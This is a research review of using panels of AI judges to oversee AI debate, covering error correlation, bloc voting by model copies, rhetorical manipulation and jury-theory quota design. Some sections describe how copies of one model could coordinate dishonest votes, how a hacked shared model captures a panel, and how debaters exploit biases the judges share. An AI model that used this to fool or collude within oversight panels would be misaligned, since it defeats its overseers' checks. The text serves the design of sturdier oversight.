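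Choosing judges from different companies did surprisingly little to make their errors differ. Errors correlated at about 0.44 within a family and 0.39 across families, and the three most similar pairs each combined judges from different companies, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 0.60. When Kohli kept only the most accurate judge from each family, the effective number of judges fell to 1.93. Asking the judges to reason step by step also made their errors more alike. Established ways of combining votes, such as weighting them by accuracy, closed at most 11% of the gap to independent judges.

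Other work broadly agrees about the size of the problem but is more optimistic about panels. *SynthAVE* (2026), a project on labelling products for online shops, used 21 combinations of model and prompt and estimated that they were worth about 2.6 effective votes. Errors correlated at 0.53 within model families and 0.34 across them, so adding a new family helped noticeably more than adding a new prompt, and the panel beat every one of its members. *SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested small models and formed all ten possible three-judge panels from its five best judges. The best panel was right 89.61% of the time, against 89.55% for the best single judge. Those judges could see a reference answer, which debate judges can't.

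Using more capable judges may not make their errors differ more. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 83 questions that a specialised judging model had confidently got wrong. Three general-purpose models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, all stronger versions than those in the study's main runs, judged the same questions. Their median verdict matched the specialised model's wrong answer on 82 of them.

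Kohli estimates that a panel of people would do better, at 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes. I would discount that comparison heavily. The estimate draws ten labels per question from the same hundred people whose majority defined the right answer, so a mistake that most people make counts as correct. None of these panels read a debate, either. A good rebuttal might correct a misconception that all the judges shared, but a slick argument might give them a new one.

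### Copies of one model vote as a bloc

The extreme case of correlated judges is several copies of one model, which designers may use because a second copy takes no extra work to set up. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) measured error correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 among copies of Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 among copies of MiniMax. One copy of the smallest Qwen3 judge in this test was right 46.3% of the time, and five copies voting together were right 48.2% of the time.

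Copies of the same model make a panel easier to manipulate because they can vote as a bloc. Suppose four of the seven judges on a panel are copies of one model and always agree. Those four are a majority, so they decide every verdict, and the other three votes never change the outcome. An argument that fools one copy fools all four. Someone who can alter the model's training or instructions therefore controls the whole panel through only four of its seven seats.

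Even without a majority, a bloc can have far more influence than its share of the seats. The table below assumes that the copies always agree and that the remaining judges vote sincerely and independently. The last column gives the panel's accuracy when every judge, including the shared model, is honest and right 80% of the time.

| Copies among seven seats | Share of seats | Chance the bloc decides, others right 80% of the time | Chance the bloc decides, others guessing | Accuracy of an honest panel |
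|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 0.08 | 0.31 | 96.7% |
| 2 | 29% | 0.26 | 0.63 | 94.2% |
| 3 | 43% | 0.59 | 0.88 | 88.1% |
| 4 | 57% | 1 | 1 | 80.0% |

Three copies of a judge that vote as a bloc lose only if all four other judges vote against them. If those four are guessing independently, they all vote the same way, with or against the bloc, one time in eight. The bloc's vote decides the outcome the other seven times.

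Copies can also make lying worthwhile when it wouldn't be for a single judge. It wasn't worthwhile for Erin alone on a secret panel of seven accurate judges. At the same stakes, two copies that both want Alice to win can expect to gain 2.6 between them against total penalties of 2, and three can expect 5.9 against 3. They don't have to communicate, since each can predict that the others will reach the same decision from the same debate and instructions. This calculation extends the voting arithmetic, and nobody has shown AI judges reasoning this way on a panel. It also leaves out one advantage for the designer, who can remove all the copies after catching one.

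Correlation can make a lone dishonest judge weaker, though. If the other six judges tend to be right or wrong together, they rarely split three against three, so the dishonest judge's vote rarely decides the verdict. A panel of similar judges may therefore be fairly safe from one corrupt outsider but very vulnerable to anything that can manipulate the model they share. Splits become more common, however, if the judges are correlated only because they all guess on the same hard questions.

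The simplest remedy is to give each model one vote, no matter how many copies of it are on the panel. Giving the three copies on the earlier panel a single vote leaves five equal judges and raises accuracy from 88.1% to 94.2% without adding any judges. A designer should apply the same rule to judges fine-tuned from the same base model, even if they have different names, and be wary of closely related models in general.

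### Panels that judged debates

Carro and colleagues tested panels on actual debates. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters, who each had three turns of up to 100 words to argue about subjects such as nuclear fusion and 3D-printed organs. They analysed 507 human judgments and more than 75,000 AI judgments across all conditions. Every judge chose between two statements before and after the debate and rated their confidence from 0 to 100.

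After collecting 216 people's judgments, the researchers sorted them into 72 groups of three who had read the same debate but never met, and calculated how each group would have voted. Majority voting was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. Weighting each vote by the person's stated confidence raised those figures to 45.8% and 65.3%. The improvement after the debate was statistically significant with both methods.

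Most of this improvement came from the debate. In a partly overlapping sample, individuals were right 61.3% of the time after a debate, almost as often as the groups. Three independent judges with that accuracy should reach about 67% by majority vote, so these panels got little of the improvement that Condorcet's theorem predicts, though with 72 groups the shortfall could be chance. The groups' 19-point gain looks large partly because majority voting amplifies whichever way the members lean. Individuals in the groups gained only 13 points, but that was enough to move the typical group from leaning wrong to leaning right. Where most of a group had started with a false general belief about the subject, the majority was still right only 41.7% of the time.

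Confidence weights helped because confident people were somewhat more reliable. Those who rated their confidence at 75 or above after the debate were right 74% of the time. The weights depend on honest self-reports, and a judge who wants to win can claim to be certain.

For the AI panels, the researchers wrote a true or false general belief into each judge's instructions, with one side outnumbering the other by one. Half of the panels therefore started with a majority primed to be wrong, which is why most of the figures below are near 50%. The panels of copies used only Claude Sonnet 4, while the mixed panels drew on five models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

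| AI panel | Before debate | After debate | After deliberation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 copies, majority vote | 50.5% | 53.8% | |
| 7 copies, majority vote | 52.5% | 56.3% | |
| 3 copies, confidence-weighted vote | 52.5% | 55.3% | |
| 7 copies, confidence-weighted vote | 63.1% | 62.1% | |
| 3 copies, forced consensus | 50.8% | 49.0% | 44.0% |
| 3 copies, free deliberation | 51.1% | 50.5% | 50.0% |
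| 7 copies, free deliberation | 50.5% | 50.9% | 48.1% |
| 3 mixed judges, free deliberation | 59.9% | 59.5% | 63.1% |
| 7 mixed judges, free deliberation | 61.3% | 58.3% | 64.3% |

(The free-deliberation rows count individual judges' answers, and the others count the panel's verdict.)

No AI panel gained significantly from the debate, and seven judges did no better than three. The three-copy majority panels show why. When two of the three copies held the true belief, accuracy rose from 88.9% to 95.5% after the debate. When two held the false one, it stayed at 12.1%. Something similar would probably happen if a debater had hacked those two copies. Weighting votes by confidence helped little, because the AI judges were more confident in whatever fitted the belief they had received, true or not.

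Carro and colleagues call these results preliminary, and the study has several limitations. The mixed panels varied both the models and the personas in the judges' instructions, so nobody can tell which mattered. The team didn't test voting with mixed panels, the arrangement a designer would most like to know about, and it tested only two panel sizes. The researchers told the AI judges to answer from their assigned belief but also to revise it for a good enough reason, and some may have followed only the first instruction. The debaters argued statements that the researchers had picked, so the study measures how panels cope with average falsehoods, whereas a trained debater would look for the falsehood that its particular panel is worst at spotting.

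### Letting the judges confer

Two changes in the last column of the table are statistically significant. Making three copies agree on a verdict lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%, and letting seven mixed judges talk raised it from 58.3% to 64.3%.

Conformity explains much of the harm. In three-copy panels without forced consensus, judges in the minority changed their answers 25.1% of the time, compared with 8.2% for judges in the majority. Under forced consensus, the figures were 53.8% and 5.1%. Part of the drop in accuracy under forced consensus may come from the scoring, since the study counted panels that never agreed (4.1%) as wrong.

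Conformity can do harm when judges give way for reasons other than better arguments. In panels of seven copies, minority judges with the true belief abandoned the right answer 16.5% of the time, while those with the false belief switched to it only 8.6% of the time. In mixed panels of seven, the rates were 11.1% and 27.8%, respectively. This reversal is the study's best evidence for mixing judges, subject to the doubt about personas.

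Discussion didn't make people more accurate either. After groups of two to four participants discussed the debate for up to ten minutes with a neutral coordinator, their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, but their confidence rose by five points. When one person deliberated with two AI judges, one assigned to each side, their accuracy rose by about three points, which could easily be chance.

Laddha and colleagues had three small models criticise and revise each other's verdicts over up to five rounds. Every configuration did worse than its strongest member alone. They argue that this happened because a bare verdict of "correct" or "incorrect" gives the judges little to discuss, so a confident mistake spreads easily. *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (2026) may reconcile the mixed results. Its model predicts that a team can recover from a wrong initial majority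 if its members voice their disagreement, and that discussion loses its advantage over voting as they withhold more dissent.

A panel of three judges that decides by majority vote misses any flaw that only one of them notices. In *Reasoning Jury* (2026), where panels checked written reasoning, majority voting made few false accusations but caught only 38% to 63% of the flaws. A moderated discussion can fix this by letting the judge who noticed the flaw show it to the others, much as the second debater does in a debate.

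None of these experiments included a judge who was lying on purpose. Deliberation helps such a judge because it can win other votes besides casting its own, and copies that give way to a majority would be easy to sway. A sensible precaution is to record every judge's vote before discussion starts. The designer can then see which judges changed their votes and in which direction, and can still measure φ, which becomes meaningless once the judges have talked each other into agreement.

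### Rhetoric that moves every judge

Even judges who never confer can be swayed by the same style of argument. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested this on 369 people, each of whom read one debate about a detective story and named the culprit. In each debate, two AI debaters drew on the same facts, but one accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect.

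The researchers then rewrote either the honest or the dishonest side's arguments in one of four ways: repeating an early piece of information to anchor the reader, padding the text, adding logical fallacies, or adding professional jargon. On average, rewriting an argument moved judgments 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.9 to 14.2. The estimates for the four techniques ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for padding, but none was statistically significant alone.

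The average probably overstates the effect of ordinary rhetoric, because Liu and colleagues first tested every rewritten debate on six AI judges and kept only those that moved at least one judge towards the rewritten side and none away from it. However, these debaters had not been trained to win, and training would select for stronger techniques.

People who could tell which side was using the trick chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Only 30% of participants who read a manipulated debate could tell. Participants were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. I wouldn't rely on that difference, because there were only four stories and the truthful side always spoke first in two of them and second in the other two, so the first two may just have been easier.

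A shift of 8.6 points is modest for one judge, but a panel enlarges it if every member is susceptible. If seven independent judges are each right 60% of the time and the liar's rhetoric lowers each of them to 51.4%, the panel's accuracy falls from 71% to 53%, twice the drop for a single judge. If the rhetoric works on only three of the seven, the panel's accuracy falls to 64%. So a panel protects against rhetoric only when some of its members are not swayed by it.

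### Which errors a mixed panel can cancel

A mixed panel helps most with weaknesses that belong to one model. The clearest case is favouritism towards a judge's own family, since judges from seven families would each favour a different one. Tricks that depend on how one model reads its instructions should cancel out too. When Laddha and colleagues told their judges to be lenient, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell by 10.2 points and Qwen3-14B's by 0.1. A debater who gets the same effect by writing in the judge's voice, as Alice did in the Google DeepMind experiments, might win only Llama's vote. This is a guess, because Laddha and colleagues put the leniency instruction in themselves and did not test one written by a debater.

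Choosing judges whose errors differ won't remove biases that most judges share. Favouring whichever answer comes first seems to be one of them. All nine of Kohli's judges leaned towards the first answer on RewardBench. In Carro and colleagues' debates, Llama-3.1-8B was right 83.3% of the time when the true side's argument came first and 42.4% when it came second, although Claude Sonnet 4 showed no such effect. Showing half of the panel the debate in reverse order is a much easier remedy than finding judges with the opposite bias.

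Other shared errors are harder to fix. Models learn from much the same text and pick up the same misconceptions. When all nine of Kohli's judges gave the same wrong answer, it was "contradiction" 51% of the time, though that was the right label for only 16.5% of questions. *JuryProbe* (2026) treats agreement among judges as poor evidence where they tend to miss the same false facts, and sends risky approvals to be checked against sources. People added to the panel may well have different misconceptions from a model's, but their taste in rhetoric may not differ as much. The debates in the detective study had to sway an AI judge before any person saw them, and they swayed people as well.

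Training makes shared errors matter more. A debater that fools one judge out of seven gains only one vote, and it needs a majority to win, so training steers debaters towards weaknesses the judges have in common. The effective number of votes measured on ordinary questions won't reflect this. A designer should measure it again on debates where one side is actively trying to mislead the panel, and repeat the test as the debaters improve.

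Choosing judges involves a trade-off between how accurate they are and how much their errors differ. Kohli's panel of the most accurate judges from each family was the least independent. Removing Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose errors closely tracked those of Claude and GPT-4o, raised the panel's accuracy by 1.3 points. Kohli suggests caution whenever the effective number of votes is less than half the number of seats. To meet that standard, nine judges would need an average correlation of about 0.125 or less, and Kohli's nine were at 0.39. Roughly halving that to 0.20 would give 3.5 effective votes, short of the required 4.5.

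## Setting the quota when judges want the right answer

Judges who want only a correct verdict may have a reason to vote against their own evidence even when no debater has manipulated another judge. Whether they have such a reason depends largely on the quota, the number of votes needed for a given verdict.

### What a pivotal vote reveals

Dev is one of five judges who have read a debate about an AI system's answer and must vote on whether to reject it. Each judge is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. Half of all answers are good, and rejecting a good answer does as much harm as passing a bad one. Dev thinks this answer is good and cares only about making the right decision.

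Dev's vote matters only when it is pivotal, which under majority rule means the other four judges have split two to two. Those votes cancel out as evidence, leaving only Dev's own evidence, which favours "good" by 4 to 1, so Dev should vote to accept. For the same reason, a judge who thinks the answer is bad should vote to reject. Every judge does best by voting sincerely, and the panel gets 5.8% of verdicts wrong.

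An even split is uninformative here only because the judges recognise good and bad answers equally well. *The Wisdom of Strategic Voting* (Han, Schoenebeck and colleagues, 2023) describes voters choosing a pandemic policy whose evidence points to high risk 90% of the time when the risk is high and 40% when it is low. Suppose each judge on Dev's panel likewise finds fault with 90% of bad answers and 40% of good ones. Four such judges rarely split evenly over a bad answer, so an even split makes the answer about seven times as likely to be good as bad. If Dev has also found a fault, that favours "bad" by only 90 to 40, or 2.25 to 1. The odds are still about 3 to 1 that the answer is good, so Dev should vote to accept it.

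Austen-Smith and Banks (1996), in *Information Aggregation, Rationality, and the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, brought this problem to the study of juries. They pointed out that most proofs of Condorcet's theorem implicitly assume sincere voting. In their model, sincere voting by everyone is not a Nash equilibrium, even though everyone wants the same thing. This means that at least one voter could do better by changing only their own vote.

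### When rejection must be unanimous

Suppose the panel rejects an answer only if all five judges vote to reject it. A designer might choose this rule to protect good answers, and with sincere judges it does. All five are wrong about a good answer with probability 0.2⁵, so the panel rejects only 0.03% of good answers. But it also passes 67% of bad ones, because it takes only one mistaken judge to pass a bad answer.

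Under this rule, Dev's vote matters only if the other four judges all vote to reject. If they vote sincerely, each of their votes multiplies the odds that the answer is bad by 4, bringing them to 256 to 1. Dev's own evidence that the answer is good divides those odds by 4, leaving 64 to 1 that it is bad. Dev should therefore vote to reject the answer even though it looked good.

But if every judge reasons this way, all five vote to reject whatever they have seen. Their votes then contain no information, and Dev should go back to trusting the evidence. The equilibrium lies in between. Judges who think the answer is bad always vote to reject it, and judges who think it is good do so with some probability s. That gives:

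chance that a judge votes to reject a bad answer = 0.8 + 0.2s

chance that a judge votes to reject a good answer = 0.2 + 0.8s

Dev is willing to vote either way only if four votes to reject favour "bad" by exactly 4 to 1, which balances Dev's own evidence:

((0.8 + 0.2s) / (0.2 + 0.8s))⁴ = 4

The fourth root of 4 is √2, so 0.8 + 0.2s = √2 × (0.2 + 0.8s), and s is about 0.555. A judge who thinks the answer is good therefore votes to reject it about 55% of the time. Each judge votes to reject a good answer with probability 0.644 and a bad one with probability 0.911. Raising these probabilities to the fifth power gives the panel's chance of rejecting each kind of answer.

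| Rule and behaviour | Good answers rejected | Bad answers passed | Wrong verdicts overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority, sincere | 5.8% | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| Unanimity to reject, sincere | 0.03% | 67% | 34% |
| Unanimity to reject, strategic | 11% | 37% | 24% |

A designer worried about safety is more likely to want the opposite rule, under which all five judges must approve an answer before anyone uses it. The same figures apply with the two kinds of answer swapped, so sincere judges would approve 0.03% of bad answers and strategic judges 11%. A strategic judge who has spotted a flaw reasons that their vote matters only if the other four found nothing wrong, and so may approve the answer anyway.

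Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer made this argument about criminal juries in 1998. *On Optimal Voting Rules with Homogeneous Preferences* (Costinot and Kartik, 2005) summarises their result. A large enough jury of strategic voters who all follow the same strategy is more likely both to convict an innocent defendant and to acquit a guilty one under unanimity than under some other rules. Adding jurors doesn't help. Under unanimity, a panel of 12 judges like Dev would reject about 14% of good answers and a huge panel about 16%, and both would pass about 37% of bad ones. A majority vote among 11 such judges is wrong only 1.2% of the time.

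Under the unanimity rule, strategic voting lowers the panel's overall error rate from 34% to 24%, so it isn't to blame for this problem. Andrew McLennan explained in 1998 why strategic voting can help a group with a common goal. If the judges use the combination of voting strategies that gives the group its best possible result, no judge can gain by switching strategies, because a gain for one would be a gain for all. That combination is therefore an equilibrium, and it must be at least as good as sincere voting.

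McLennan's argument applies only to the best equilibrium, and a panel can end up in a worse one. If Dev expects the other four always to vote to accept, Dev's vote can't change the outcome, so a panel that accepts every answer is also in equilibrium, and it is wrong half the time. Even the best equilibrium under unanimity has an error rate of 20%. The judges can reach it by agreeing that four of them will always vote to reject, which leaves the decision to the fifth. No other way of voting does better under this rule, so five judges are at best as accurate as one.

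### Whether voters reason this way

People vote somewhat as the theory predicts. Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000), in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, put people into juries of three or six and gave each person private evidence that was right 70% of the time. For a unanimous jury, the equation above predicts that people with evidence of innocence will vote to convict 31% of the time in a jury of three and 65% of the time in a jury of six. In the experiment, they did so 36% and 48% of the time.

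The verdicts fit the theory less well. Unanimity led to fewer wrongful convictions than majority rule, although in theory it might have led to more. This is probably largely because members of the larger juries voted against their evidence less often than predicted. If they do so 48% of the time instead of the predicted 65%, and the rest of the model holds, the rate of wrongful convictions by a jury of six falls from 19% to 7%. So the experiment is good evidence that people respond to the voting rule, but weaker evidence that unanimity leads small juries to convict more innocent people.

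In most experiments of this kind, participants know exactly how reliable everyone's evidence is, but no debate judge would. In *Jury Voting without Objective Probability*, Li and Suzuki (2015) withheld this information, compared votes under majority and unanimity rules, and found that participants still voted strategically.

No published experiment appears to test whether AI judges draw conclusions from being pivotal. The benchmark for AI voters described earlier tests a different skill, since it compares votes with the voter's own preferences. An AI judge can't make the inference if it doesn't know it is on a panel, or doesn't know the quota. But training might produce the same behaviour without explicit reasoning. If judges earn a reward whenever the panel's verdict is correct, they share a goal, and training would favour whatever pattern of votes gets more verdicts right. Under a unanimity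 rule, that pattern includes voting against one's own evidence.

Li and Suzuki's comparison would be easy to adapt to AI judges. A designer could show the judges the same debates, tell some that the majority decides and others that rejection must be unanimous, and count how many votes change. A judge that reports its own view should vote the same way under either rule.

### A quota that suits the losses

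The designer may not need to know how the judges reason. Costinot and Kartik prove that when everyone shares a goal, the best voting rule is the same whether the judges all vote strategically, all vote sincerely, or some do each.

With Dev's panel, the best rule follows from counting the evidence. If k of the five judges think the answer is bad and 5 − k think it is good, the odds that it is bad are:

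4ᵏ / 4⁵⁻ᵏ = 4²ᵏ⁻⁵

Three such judges give odds of 4 to 1 that the answer is bad, four give 64 to 1, and five give 1,024 to 1. If rejecting a good answer does R times as much harm as passing a bad one, the panel should reject when the odds are greater than R to 1. The best quota is therefore the smallest k for which 4²ᵏ⁻⁵ is greater than R.

| Votes needed to reject | Good answers rejected | Bad answers passed | Best when R is between |
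|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 0.03% | 1/1,024 and 1/64 |
| 2 | 26% | 0.7% | 1/64 and 1/4 |
| 3 | 5.8% | 5.8% | 1/4 and 4 |
| 4 | 0.7% | 26% | 4 and 64 |
| 5 | 0.03% | 67% | 64 and 1,024 |

With the right quota, judges who share the designer's view of the losses have no reason to misreport. When R = 10, for example, the best quota is four, so Dev's vote is pivotal when three of the other judges vote to reject and one votes to accept. If Dev thinks the answer is good, three judgments count against it and two count for it. The odds that it is bad are then 4 to 1, below the 10 to 1 needed to reject, so Dev should vote to accept. If Dev thinks the answer is bad, the odds are 64 to 1 and Dev should vote to reject.

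Costinot and Kartik's proof generalises this check. Exactly one rule would give the right decision for every possible combination of evidence if all of it were public. Under that rule, sincere votes always produce the decision everyone wants, so nobody gains by voting differently. Under any other rule, some combination of evidence leads to a wrong decision, however the judges vote. The same rule is therefore best for both naive and strategic judges.

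Unanimity is the right rule for this panel if rejecting a good answer is at least 64 times as bad as passing a bad one. Dev would then keep a favourable view even given four votes to reject, so the strategic problem disappears. The problem in the earlier example came from combining a very demanding quota with equal losses.

The best quota also depends on how many answers are bad. If 95% of answers are good, as they might be late in training, the starting odds are 19 to 1 against an answer being bad. With equal losses, the designer should then require four votes to reject, because three are too few. A weaker judge's vote counts for less. If judges are right only 60% of the time, each vote to reject multiplies the odds by 1.5 instead of 4. With these judges and even starting odds, unanimity is the best rule when R is between about 3.4 and 7.6. Above that range, even five votes don't justify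 a rejection.

The alarmist judges find fault with 40% of good answers, and the best quota for them is four when both kinds of error are equally bad. Under sincere voting, raising the quota from three to four cuts wrong verdicts from 16% to 8.4%. A designer who measures the judges' accuracy on good and bad answers separately can make this correction, but a single accuracy figure would not show that it is needed.

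The theorem covers judges who think only a few steps ahead, judges of unequal accuracy and judges with correlated errors, although the best rule may then have to give some judges more weight than others. Its main limitation is that each judge's evidence can only point one way or the other. A judge who is 95% sure and a judge who is 55% sure cast the same vote, and no quota can recover the difference. To capture it, the designer would have to let judges report how strong their evidence is, which creates new opportunities to misreport.

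### Mistrials and discussion

The case against unanimity assumed that a jury acquits whenever it fails to convict. But Povilonis (2026) reports that in 49 American states, a jury in a serious criminal case must be unanimous either to convict or to acquit, and otherwise reaches no verdict. Peter Coughlan argued in 2000 that the possibility of such a mistrial can make sincere voting an equilibrium again, and that unanimity then avoids errors better than any other rule.

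Suppose all five judges on Dev's panel must agree on either verdict, and a new panel hears the debate if they don't. Dev, who thinks the answer is good, is now pivotal whenever the other four agree. If they vote to accept, Dev's vote to accept gives a verdict that is right with odds of 1,024 to 1. If they vote to reject, joining them would give a verdict that is right with odds of only 64 to 1. Dev can do better by voting to accept, because the debate then goes to a new panel, and a later panel that agrees will be right with odds of 1,024 to 1. Dev should therefore vote sincerely in both cases.

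Dev should also vote sincerely if a new panel is expensive. Given what Dev has seen, the other four judges are about four times as likely to all agree with Dev as to all disagree, so a sincere vote prevents more retrials than it causes.

This rule gets only about 0.1% of final verdicts wrong, using an average of three panels, or 15 votes. A simple majority of 15 judges would be wrong 0.4% of the time. The rule does better because it spends few votes on easy answers and many on hard ones. However, the calculation assumes that each panel's errors are independent, and a second panel built from the same models would probably repeat the first one's mistakes. If the designer can't hold another debate, some answers may also be left without a verdict. Using those answers anyway amounts to accepting them, which brings back the original problem.

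Coughlan's other reply was that jurors talk before they vote. If Dev's panel takes a practice vote first, nobody has a reason to lie, because a false report could only mislead colleagues who want the same thing. Everyone then knows how the evidence divides. If it favors rejection three to two, all five vote to reject, even under a unanimity rule. The overall error rate is therefore 5.8% whatever the quota.

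Feddersen accepted that leaving out deliberation was a limitation, but in an interview in Chen (2002), *Judging the Jury Vote*, he said that unanimity seemed to promote discussion less well than people had thought. The AI panels that Carro and colleagues tested give a more direct reason for caution. Coughlan's argument needs judges who share evidence and weigh it properly, but judges on these panels who were forced to reach a consensus often gave way to the majority whether or not they were right.

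Judges can also share information by voting in turn. Alpern and Chen (2021), in *Optimizing Voting Order on Sequential Juries*, studied judges who see the earlier votes and try to vote correctly. With three judges, the best order is the median judge first, then the ablest, then the weakest. If the ablest goes first, the others may copy that vote, and if the ablest goes last, the first two may already have settled the verdict. Voting in turn is more accurate only when abilities differ enough. A secret simultaneous vote is more accurate for a panel of similar judges, which adds to the case against an open count.

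### Judges who should abstain

Some judges may not have understood the debate well enough for their votes to help. *The Swing Voter's Curse* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1995) showed that poorly informed voters can do better by abstaining, even if voting is no burden to them.

In their example, voters choose between the status quo and an alternative that may be cheap or expensive to carry out. Everyone prefers the alternative if it is cheap and the status quo if it is expensive. At least one voter knows whether it is cheap, and the rest think there is a 90% chance that it is expensive. Based on those odds alone, an uninformed voter would choose the status quo. But if all the uninformed voters do so, one of their votes can be decisive only when somebody else has voted for the alternative, and only an informed voter who knows it is cheap would do that. An uninformed vote is therefore decisive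 only when it is wrong. If all the uninformed voters choose the alternative instead, each of them would rather switch back to the status quo.

Abstaining solves the problem by leaving the decision to informed voters. Once the other uninformed voters abstain, an uninformed voter can change the result only by voting against the one informed voter. The idea comes from the "winner's curse" in auctions, where the company that wins an oil lease learns from winning that every other bidder thought the lease was worth less.

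Feddersen and Pesendorfer prove that an uninformed voter who is undecided between the two candidates is strictly better off abstaining, and that large elections with strategic voters almost always choose the candidate a fully informed electorate would choose. In *The Swing Voter's Curse*, a comment on that paper, Fey and Kim (2000) addressed an error that Bahar Leventoglu had found in the original. Battaglini, Morton and Palfrey tested the theory in *The Swing Voters Curse in the Laboratory*, varying how much voters knew, how many partisans took part and how likely each state was. Their results supported the equilibrium predictions and clearly rejected the idea that people just vote for whatever looks best on their own information.

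The effect can be large on a small panel. Suppose Carla is right 90% of the time, Dev and Erin are each right 60% of the time, and all three want the truth. The panel is right 79% of the time if everyone votes sincerely and the majority decides, but 90% of the time if Dev and Erin abstain and leave the decision to Carla.

Letting judges abstain may not be enough, though. If Erin votes and a coin toss breaks ties, Dev does better by voting too, since abstaining would lower the panel's accuracy from 79% to 75%. Each of them should abstain only if the other does. A designer who knows the judges' records can avoid the problem by weighting the votes. Carla's vote gives odds of 9 to 1 in favor of her answer, while Dev's and Erin's votes together give only 2.25 to 1 when they agree, so the best rule for this panel is to follow Carla's vote alone. Abstention is more useful when competence varies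 from debate to debate and only the judge knows when it is low, but nobody has shown that AI judges know this well enough.

### Adding more judges

Condorcet's result that large panels are almost always right can still hold when judges vote strategically, depending on the quota. Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2026), in *Information Comparison of Order Statistics, with Applications to Auctions and Voting*, allow evidence to vary in strength. They rank the judges from the strongest evidence for rejection to the weakest. If rejection takes k votes, the verdict depends on whether the kth judge's evidence for rejection is strong enough.

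When the quota is a fixed share of the panel, such as a half or two thirds, the pivotal judge stays somewhere in the middle of the ranking. Random variation there disappears as the panel grows, so the verdict becomes reliable. If rejection must be unanimous, the verdict depends on the judge with the weakest evidence for rejection. A growing panel then becomes reliable only if a judge can sometimes have almost conclusive evidence that the answer is good. Dev's colleagues never have evidence stronger than 4 to 1, so their error rates level off at 16% and 37%.

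That condition may be easier to meet in AI debate than in a criminal trial. A judge who has checked the last disputed step of a debate has evidence that outweighs what four opposing votes imply. Requiring unanimity should therefore cause less trouble when judges can clearly check that step than when they must rely on an impression.

For smaller panels, Di Tillio and colleagues show that if the designer adds one judge and either keeps the quota or raises it by one, at least one of those choices leaves the deciding judge's evidence at least as informative as before. If a judge is removed at random from the larger panel, the judge who decides the smaller panel's verdict is always one of the two who would decide the larger panel's under those quotas, so that judge's evidence can't be more informative than both of theirs. However, with equal losses and sincere votes, a panel that adds a sixth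 judge with Dev's accuracy still gets 5.8% of verdicts wrong, whether it needs three or four votes to reject.

Han and colleagues offer some reassurance about bad equilibria, such as the panel that accepts everything. They consider equilibria in which no group of voters could gain much by changing their votes together. As the number of voters grows, every such equilibrium leads to the decision the majority would favour if they knew the facts. Sincere voting leads to that decision only when it is also an equilibrium. These results describe very large electorates, so a designer with seven judges can't rely on them.

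### Judges who are stricter than the designer

Judges can agree with one another about what counts as a good verdict and still disagree with the designer. An AI judge trained to be cautious might think passing a bad answer is far worse than rejecting a good one, while the designer thinks they are equally bad. *Optimal Decision Mechanisms for Committees* (Kattwinkel and Winter, 2026) works out the best rule for this case. In its example, nine judges, each right two thirds of the time, would convict on three votes, while the designer would want five.

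Suppose these judges decide whether to reject an answer, and half of all answers are good. The judges consider passing a bad answer 16 times as harmful as rejecting a good one. With a quota of three, they get the rule they want and vote honestly, but the panel rejects 62% of good answers and is wrong 32% of the time by the designer's standard.

Raising the quota to five makes the panel less accurate, even though only 14% of its verdicts would be wrong if judges voted honestly. A judge who thinks the answer is good is now pivotal when four others vote to reject it, and four such votes are more than enough to persuade a judge this cautious to reject it too. In the equilibrium where all judges follow the same strategy, those who think the answer is good vote to reject it 59% of the time. The panel then rejects 93% of good answers, and 47% of its verdicts are wrong.

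Kattwinkel and Winter show that the best rule rejects an answer only when the number of votes against it is neither too low nor too high. With the numbers above, rejecting on four to eight votes and accepting on nine is nearly the best possible rule. A judge who falsely votes to reject might raise the count from three to four and get the rejection they want. But they might also raise it from eight to nine and make the panel accept an answer that eight other judges voted to reject. For these judges, the risk slightly outweighs the benefit, so they vote honestly. The panel is wrong 21% of the time, compared with 32% under a quota of three.

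This rule is ingenious but hard to use. The designer has to commit in advance to accepting an answer that every judge rejected. If the judges' errors are correlated, unanimous votes will be much more common than the calculation assumes. The judges also mustn't coordinate, because nine who want to reject an answer could have one of them vote to accept it. Kattwinkel and Winter cite Ali and Bohren (2019), who found that banning deliberation can help under rules of this kind.

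Removing the disagreement between the designer and the judges would be better. Kattwinkel and Winter prove that the designer can get the ideal result only if the judges would decide as the designer would for every possible division of the evidence. With human jurors, that depends mostly on luck or selection. With AI judges, the designer can at least state the relative harms in the instructions, then use answers of known quality to test whether the judges follow them.

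The rule has a precedent in ancient Jewish law, under which a court that voted unanimously to convict in a death penalty case had to acquit the defendant. Kattwinkel and Winter see the Jewish rule as a way to get honest votes from judges who are too ready to convict. *When Consensus Acquits* offers another explanation, that it guarded against courts that weren't free to decide. On that reading, unanimity suggested that somebody might have captured the court, and the rule made capturing all the judges useless to anyone who wanted a conviction.

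## Combining votes when a judge wants one side to win

A partisan judge wants one side to win whatever the truth, whereas even a judge who is far too strict cares whether an answer is good. No way of counting votes will change what the partisan wants. A decision rule can at most limit what the partisan achieves and avoid giving honest judges reasons to lie as well.

### Two answers

With two answers, majority rule is strategy-proof only in the sense that judges do best by voting for the side they want to win, which may not be the side they believe is right. If Erin wants Alice to beat Bob, she can vote for Alice without reading the debate, and her vote then carries no information about who is right.

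Majority rule does cap Erin's influence. The table below shows how much damage partisans for Alice can do on a panel of seven, assuming that each honest judge is right 80% of the time, their errors are independent, and Alice is right in half of the debates.

| Partisans for Alice | Alice wins when Bob is right | Bob wins when Alice is right | Wrong verdicts overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.3% | 3.3% | 3.3% |
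| 1 | 9.9% | 1.7% | 5.8% |
| 2 | 26% | 0.7% | 13% |
| 3 | 59% | 0.2% | 30% |
| 4 | 100% | 0% | 50% |

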